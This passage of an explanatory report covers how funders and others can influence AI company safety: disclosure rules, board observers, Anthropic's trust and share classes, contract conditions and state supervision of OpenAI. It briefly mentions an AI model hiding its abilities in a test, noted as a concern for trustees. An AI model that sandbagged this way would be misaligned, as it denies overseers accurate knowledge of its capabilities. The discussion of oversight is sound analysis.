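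The holdings of important people at the company can go undisclosed under the same rules. Benjamin Mann has been with Anthropic since it began, and the company acknowledges that people often call him a co-founder. But Lichtenberg found that he is not in the ownership table, so the size of his stake is unknown.

The exhibits include an investors' rights agreement. Such agreements often have a schedule naming the investors who signed, although a company can sometimes omit it. Tax returns could identify the nonprofit that received Moskovitz's shares in early 2025. If it is a private foundation that uses the calendar year, its 2025 return was due in November 2026 at the latest and must list the shares and name the donor. A public charity can keep the donor's name private.

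### Who discloses what

| Information | Who discloses it | When | Duty | What remains hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grants and amounts | Funders | After each grant or round; yearly on tax returns | Tax law for foundations and charities; otherwise voluntary | Failed applications |
| Reasons for a grant | Open Philanthropy for some grants, including OpenAI's | When it publishes the grant | Voluntary | Most detailed reasoning since 2016, and changes a grantee asked for |
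| Personal ties to grantees | GiveWell publicly; Coefficient's staff internally | In periodic updates | Voluntary | Coefficient's internal lists |
| Recusals by a funder's staff or directors | GiveWell, for Daniela Amodei | In periodic updates | Voluntary | How often she stands aside; other funders' recusals |
| Confidentiality agreements between funders and AI companies | Usually nobody, unless a lawsuit or filing reveals them | Often never | Usually none | Whether they exist, what they cover and when they end |
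| A director leaving a private company or nonprofit | The company or nonprofit | When it chooses; later in state or tax records | State or tax law for lists of directors; the announcement is voluntary | The reason, and who had the right to fill the seat |
| A director leaving a listed company | The company | Within four business days | Securities law | The reason, unless an executive knows of a disagreement |
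| A trustee leaving Anthropic's trust | Anthropic | When it chooses, in most cases | No specific rule | The reason, and sometimes the departure itself for months |
| Deals with directors, executives, large shareholders or their relatives | Listed companies | In the prospectus, then yearly | Securities law, above $120,000 | Smaller deals and most friendships |
| Shareholdings | Listed companies | In the prospectus, then yearly | Securities law, for directors, top executives and owners of more than 5% of a voting class | Most early philanthropic investors' stakes |

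## Other ways for a funder to keep influence over safety

A funder whose employee sits on an AI company's board gets one vote and a lot of information that its grantmakers are usually not allowed to use. It could instead send an observer, help set up a body of independent trustees, attach written conditions to its money, or rely on public officials to supervise the company. AI companies have tried most of these, although the best-tested written conditions come from medicine.

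### Tallinn and the observer seat

Tallinn knew Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, long before investing in the company. Semafor reported that Tallinn had doubted AI was a serious threat until 2009, when he talked for four hours with Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He met Amodei through the institute, and contacted him as soon as he heard that Amodei was leaving OpenAI.

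He had mixed feelings about leading Anthropic's first funding round in 2021. He liked the idea of a company focused on safety, but he also called it "proliferation".

Some accounts describe Tallinn as an observer on Anthropic's board, but the role is unconfirmed. He backed Muehlhauser, a former head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, instead of taking a board seat himself.

In March 2023 Tallinn's Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI developers to pause their most advanced work for six months. Anthropic did not sign. Jack Clark, a co-founder, said the company has a policy of not signing petitions. Tallinn was disappointed and said "Plan A failed," referring to his attempt to steer AI companies by investing in them. He also complained that people who worried about AI in private avoided acting on their concerns in public.

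Tallinn still thought Anthropic was more careful than any other laboratory he had seen. He credited it with holding back its Claude chatbot, which it could have released much earlier. But he was not sure that Anthropic, or anyone, should be building such systems, and he wanted governments to cap the computing power that companies could use to train them.

The letter is weak evidence of how much an observer can achieve, because managers decide which petitions a company signs and a full director might have failed too. It is better evidence that an observer can speak freely, since Tallinn criticized the company's whole line of work without revealing anything confidential, and was still doing so in December 2026. An observer's contract normally restricts what they can reveal from meetings but leaves them free to give opinions based on public facts.

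It is unclear whether Tallinn holds any role at Anthropic now. If he was an observer, his right to attend probably ended in November 2026, because investors' observer rights usually lapse when a company goes public. Moskovitz's observer role would probably have ended then too, if he had not already given it up. Listed companies rarely want observers, who would receive inside information without a director's duties.

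An observer seat is therefore a way for a funder to learn about a private company for a few years. Even then, the company can exclude the observer from the most sensitive discussions, which may be the ones a safety funder cares about most.

The seat would be more useful if the contract named those subjects. Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, whose members in October 2026 were Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report. A funder interested in testing would probably learn more from this committee's meetings than from full board meetings about revenue and computing contracts. It could ask for the right to attend the committee's meetings, and for written permission to use what it hears when choosing grants.

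### How Anthropic's trustees choose directors

At the close of a 2023 funding round, Anthropic created Class T stock, which lets its Long-Term Benefit Trust elect directors. The company pays the five trustees only for their time, according to Anthropic's announcement of Ben Bernanke's appointment.

*Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reported that the trust could elect four of the seven directors by the time of the stock-market listing. One of those four seats needs an additional approval, so the trust can fill only three by itself. Shareholders elect the other three directors in a general vote.

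Anthropic has five classes of stock, which separate the right to vote from the right to profits:

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
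| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires it | Yes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects a majority of directors | No |

Buying Class A shares would give a charitable funder almost no influence. A funder with 1% of them would have about 0.5% of the general vote and no say over the trust's four seats. The founders can outvote all other shareholders combined on the remaining three seats. Outside shareholders could decide a vote mainly when most founders cannot agree on how to vote their special share. According to Lichtenberg, that share then follows the split among Class A shareholders.

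The founders' share disappears once fewer than three of them have remained in their joint company for 90 days. The trust's share has no expiry date, so the trust should become more powerful as the founders leave. Once the founders' share is gone, the other directors will also start to serve staggered three-year terms, which makes it harder for an outside investor to replace them quickly.

### Who the trustees are

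The first five trustees, Shah, Bahl, Matheny, Christiano and Zach Robinson, all led organisations that Open Philanthropy or GiveWell had funded. Robinson ran the Centre for Effective Altruism and had been Open Philanthropy's chief of staff, and Shah had been a managing director at GiveWell. These ties gave funders no right to instruct the trustees, but a funder such as Open Philanthropy could expect them to understand its concerns about AI.

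Their successors have weaker ties to these funders. Richard Fontaine's think tank has received Open Philanthropy grants. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court judge, led the Carnegie Endowment when Karnofsky went to work there. Bernanke joined in the summer of 2026 and the physicist Christopher Stubbs in October. Neither has an obvious connection to AI safety funders.

Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* that Cuéllar left the trust in August 2026 to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. There is no sign that he did anything improper as a trustee. But a trustee who might want a job at the company has a reason to stay on good terms with its managers, and a ban on owning shares doesn't remove that reason. Anthropic could require trustees to wait a year or two after leaving the trust before joining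 its staff.

Existing trustees choose new ones by majority vote, for one-year terms that can be renewed without limit. According to Zinner, they must first notify the board's nominating and governance committee. Daniela Amodei, the company's president, sits on that committee, so she hears in advance who may join the body that oversees the company. She has no formal veto, but her objection would probably influence a group of five people who work with her regularly. Most listed companies need independent directors on this committee, but KSL reported that Anthropic is using an exemption for companies controlled by one large voter.

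### Whether the trust has real power

Anthropic justifies the trust by arguing that investors will always press for returns, so people without a financial stake should choose most of the directors. The trustees can also advise managers directly on risks, and they get early warning of some decisions. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a LessWrong post by loops (2026), reports that under the company's charter before the listing, these decisions included handing over a sufficiently capable model or transferring a majority of the shares. The trust could then ask the directors it had chosen to oppose the plan, or replace them.

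A united trust has a stronger position than Muehlhauser, who had one of four votes, because it can change the majority. A trust also avoids most of the difficulties of a funder-director, because trustees do not need to work for a funder or report to one.

But the majority that the trust gained in April 2026 at first lasted only until May, when Kreps stepped down. That left three directors from the trust and three others, with the chief executive, Dario Amodei, holding the deciding vote in a tie. The trust had still not filled the seat by 7 October, loops wrote. Kingston, a business ethicist, reviewed the trust's progress on a forum and answered "Kinda" to the question of whether it had really elected a majority.

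A vacancy is easy to fill, and the trustees may have been taking care over an important choice just before a listing. But if they had taken their majority seriously, they would have had a candidate ready. Instead, they let the company's managers regain the advantage for at least four months, while Anthropic was preparing the rules that would govern it as a listed company.

Critics worry more about who can change the trust. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, described a rule that let a supermajority of stockholders amend the trust without the trustees' consent. Anthropic has defended this rule as a safeguard in case an experimental design goes wrong, and planned for the required supermajority to rise as the trust gained power. Stein-Perlman replied in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* that outsiders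 could not judge the trust without knowing the size of the required supermajority.

The listing moved this power towards the founders. Mowshowitz read the 2026 filing as allowing the founders to overrule the trust if the employees side with them. This arrangement protects the trust against an outside investor who wants faster growth, but if Anthropic's own leaders misjudge a risk, the trust can resist them only while they lack the employees' support. OpenAI's staff strongly supported their chief executive in 2023, when the value of their shares was at stake.

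The trust exists for a purpose and has no human beneficiaries who could sue the trustees for neglecting that purpose. According to the 2023 description, the company could enforce the trust, and so could groups of stockholders who had held a large enough part of the company for long enough. A charitable investor might be able to join such a group, but donors without shares and the public could not.

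The other complaint is that the trustees lack expertise in AI safety. In its filing, Anthropic put AI safety first among the fields that trustees should know, but the trust has had no technical AI safety researcher since Christiano left in April 2024. Bernanke understands financial crises, Fontaine understands national security, Shah understands global health, and Stubbs has experience judging difficult scientific evidence for the US government. These backgrounds are useful, but none of the four has made a career of working out whether an AI model is hiding its abilities in a test. They can ask experts, but a trustee who depends on Anthropic's own staff for explanations is badly placed to notice what the staff have missed.

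The resignations of Matheny and Christiano over their other work suggest that suitable experts are hard to find. A retired researcher, or an academic who takes no money from AI companies or their investors, would have fewer conflicts. One seat was still empty at the time of the listing, so the trustees had an opportunity to appoint someone like this.

A funder cannot easily use the trust to learn about Anthropic, because the funder has no seat on it and the trustees owe the funder no reports. The public learns a little more from the trust's commentary at the end of Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), the first in a planned annual series. The commentary gives the trustees a regular place to criticize the company if they want to, but it is less independent than a separate statement would be because it appears in the company's own report.

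A funder can best shape such a trust before it is set up. A funder who leads a company's first funding round can ask for seats reserved for safety researchers, a budget for outside advice, a deadline for filling vacancies and a rule that no group of insiders can abolish the trust. Afterwards, the funder can only suggest candidates and argue in public.

### Written conditions on money

The Gates Foundation has spent more than twenty years putting charitable conditions into contracts with drug and vaccine makers. It calls its main requirement "global access". A company that takes its money must share what it learns promptly and widely, and make the resulting products available and affordable to the people in developing countries who most need them. The company can usually charge whatever it likes in rich countries.

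A vaccine against meningitis A shows how well a specific condition can work. In 2001 the foundation gave $70 million to a project run by the World Health Organization and PATH, a health nonprofit. African officials had told the project they could not afford more than about 50 cents a dose. Large Western manufacturers were not interested at that price, so the project arranged for the Serum Institute of India to receive the technology and sell the vaccine for less than 50 cents a dose. Campaigns began in 2010, and meningitis A epidemics have since almost disappeared from the region.

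The foundation also buys shares on these terms. In 2019 it invested $55 million in the German company BioNTech for work on HIV and tuberculosis. In such deals it commonly gets the right to make the company buy back its shares, or find another buyer, if the company breaks the charitable terms. Some agreements also give it a licence to the technology, so that another manufacturer can supply poor countries if the first one loses interest. US tax law also requires a foundation that makes this kind of charitable investment to get yearly reports on how the company uses the money.

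BioNTech also shows the limits of this approach. A year later it developed one of the main Covid-19 vaccines with Pfizer, and rich countries bought most of the early doses. The foundation's agreement covered other diseases, so its shares gave it little power over who received the vaccine. An AI funder has the same problem on a larger scale, because a company may change its products completely within two years, and conditions for "the next language model" could soon cover nothing important.

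A safety agreement would need to specify at least the following:

- Which models it covers. It could include every model above a stated level of computing power or ability, whatever the company calls it.
- What the company must do. For example, it might have to give two named outside laboratories a month with each model before release, and let them publish a summary.
- What the funder receives, and whether it may use the results to choose grants.
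- Who decides whether the company complied. An independent expert would be better than either side.
- What happens after a breach.
- How long the terms last, and whether they bind anyone who buys the company.

The wording of a promise matters: in 2023, OpenAI promised alignment work a share of the computing power it had already secured. A funder could have asked instead for a share of each year's computing power, and for a yearly audit.

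Safety is harder to put in a contract than a price. A health ministry knows at once if a vaccine costs 80 cents instead of 50, but a careless safety test can look much like a careful one. A company might also pass every test in the agreement and still release a model with a danger that nobody foresaw when they signed. The contract should therefore focus on actions an outsider can verify, such as giving access to testers, and leave people who can examine the model to judge whether it is safe enough.

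As a signatory, the funder is the obvious party to enforce the contract, but it may not want to. Suing a grantee is expensive and ends the relationship, and if the funder owns shares in the company, a lawsuit could lower their value. A contract can reduce this problem by letting an arbitrator act on a complaint from the outside testers, or by making the penalty automatic. If the money was a gift for a stated charitable purpose, the state attorney general may also be able to act.

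It is also hard to find an effective penalty. Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI totalled $30 million, while Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from its listing and a private share sale on the same day. Returning a $30 million grant would make little difference to a company with that much money. Buying back a funder's shares can even suit a company that would benefit from losing a critical shareholder.

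Anthropic's commercial partners have more effective terms. The chipmaker AMD agreed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's stock in stages, as Anthropic received and used AMD's chips. Rijo reported that Google can make $30 billion of funding depend on revenue targets. Broadcom agreed to take notes, a form of debt, in place of rent for its equipment. The notes carry 9% interest, or 13% if Anthropic issues them during a period of breach. In the first year, the extra 4 percentage points would cost $1.68 billion on the full $42 billion of notes, compared with $1.2 million on a $30 million loan from a charity.

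A charitable funder can also pay in stages, even if its payments are smaller. Open Philanthropy could have made each yearly payment to OpenAI depend on a published safety test or an outside review. OpenAI would have had good reason to comply in 2017, but much less after Microsoft invested in 2019. Several funders could keep some bargaining power for longer by agreeing on one set of conditions, which a large commercial investor could also add to its own contract.

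Contract conditions can stay in force after the people who wrote them have left. When Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, the contract created an independent board to protect the brand's social mission. In 2022 that board was still willing and able to go to court to stop Unilever from selling the brand's Israeli business to a local company. The judge refused to block the sale, which went ahead, and the two sides later settled. In a safety agreement, the right to delay a release during a dispute would be worth more than the right to sue afterwards, because harm may follow soon after the release.

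### Public supervision of OpenAI

OpenAI began as a charity, so two state attorneys general had authority over its restructuring: Kathleen Jennings of Delaware, where it was incorporated, and Rob Bonta of California, where it operated. Either could have sued to stop the restructuring. In October 2025 they agreed not to sue, in return for promises from OpenAI about safety and control.

The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the business, which became a public benefit corporation. The stake was worth about $130 billion at the company's valuation at the time, $500 billion. The foundation controls the company through a separate right to appoint and remove its directors, so it does not need a majority of the shares. Anthropic's trust has a similar power, except that the foundation chooses the whole board and gains financially when the company grows.

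The foundation has a safety and security committee that can stop the company from releasing a model. On safety and security issues, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. This rule is stricter than the one for an ordinary public benefit corporation. It would have helped a funder-director who wanted to delay a profitable model, because other directors could not properly object that investors would lose money.

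The committee's chair at the time of the agreement was Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. The chair may not be a director of the company, but can attend its board meetings as an observer and receive the same papers as its directors. Unlike most observers, the chair also leads a committee that can block a release.

Both attorneys general get regular meetings with OpenAI and advance notice of important changes to its governance. They can ask questions that a donor cannot, and they can go to court if OpenAI breaks its promises. They have no shares or grant relationship to protect. The agreements are also public, so a journalist or former employee who sees OpenAI break a term knows where to report it.

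Critics objected most to the overlap between the two boards. When the restructuring took effect, seven of the foundation's eight directors, including Altman, also sat on the company's board. Kolter was the exception. If the company's directors approved a risky release, nearly the same people would decide, as the foundation's directors, whether to overrule or dismiss them. The agreement with Delaware gave OpenAI a year to have at least two foundation directors who were not on the company's board, but two directors could only raise concerns, since the other six could outvote them.

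A reasonable argument for some overlap is that directors who serve on both boards know what the company is doing, while a separate foundation board could end up relying on whatever managers chose to tell it. The old board's surprise at the launch of ChatGPT illustrates that danger. But OpenAI could have solved this by giving every foundation director the access that Kolter has. A foundation board with a majority of outsiders would then have had the information and some distance from the company.

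The overlap also makes OpenAI's own directors funder-directors. The foundation has promised $25 billion for health and for making society more resilient to AI, so it may become one of the largest donors in the field. Most of the people who decide whether it pays for research into the dangers of OpenAI's models also have a duty to the company that sells those models. The foundation's wealth depends on the company too, and a 10% rise in the company's value would have added $13 billion to the foundation's original stake.

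The agreements may change. One expert told Fortune in June 2026 that OpenAI might ask the attorneys general to modify the terms if the structure made it hard to sell shares to the public at a good price. Voters elect both attorneys general, and a successor may have other priorities. Few of their staff will be experts in AI. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, asked who at an AI company can really say no. The attorneys general may be able to say no to OpenAI in court, but probably not in the few days before a release.

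A private funder has no special rights under these agreements. It can send evidence to the attorneys general, pay independent experts to do the same, and support groups that check whether OpenAI keeps its promises. Because it has no confidential information, it can do all of this publicly. The attorneys general normally cannot tell it what they learn in their meetings.

This kind of supervision also depends on OpenAI's history as a charity. Anthropic has always been a for-profit company, so no attorney general has the same authority over it. A funder who wanted a similar arrangement at a new company could give the money to an independent charity, which would invest it in the company in return for the right to appoint some of the company's directors. The state would then supervise the charity but would have no direct authority over the company's safety decisions.

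### How the arrangements compare with a board seat

The table describes each arrangement from the point of view of a funder that wants to influence safety at one company.

| Arrangement | Access | Voting power | Conflict of interest | Freedom to speak | Durability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board seat | Almost all company information, but mostly not for the funder's own use | One vote | High, because the director owes loyalty to the company and also works for or represents the funder | Low on anything confidential | Until the director leaves, unless the funder has a right to name a successor |
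| Board observer | Most board papers, except those the company withholds | None | Moderate, and higher if the funder owns shares | Free to give opinions; the contract limits the rest | Usually ends by the time the company lists its shares |
| Independent trustees | The trustees receive some advance notice; the funder receives nothing | The trustees elect a majority of directors; the funder has no vote | Low for the funder; trustees may have ties to managers or donors | Free for the funder; limited for trustees | No expiry date at Anthropic, but founders and employees may be able to overrule the trust |
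| Written conditions | Whatever reports the contract requires | None, though the company must do what it has agreed to | Low, unless the funder owns shares | Free if the contract allows publication | As long as the contract lasts and someone is willing to enforce it |
| Public supervision | Officials get meetings and notice; the funder sees only public information | None for officials or the funder; officials can sue | Low for the funder and officials; high for directors on both of OpenAI's boards | Free for the funder; limited for officials | Until officials agree to change the terms or stop enforcing them |
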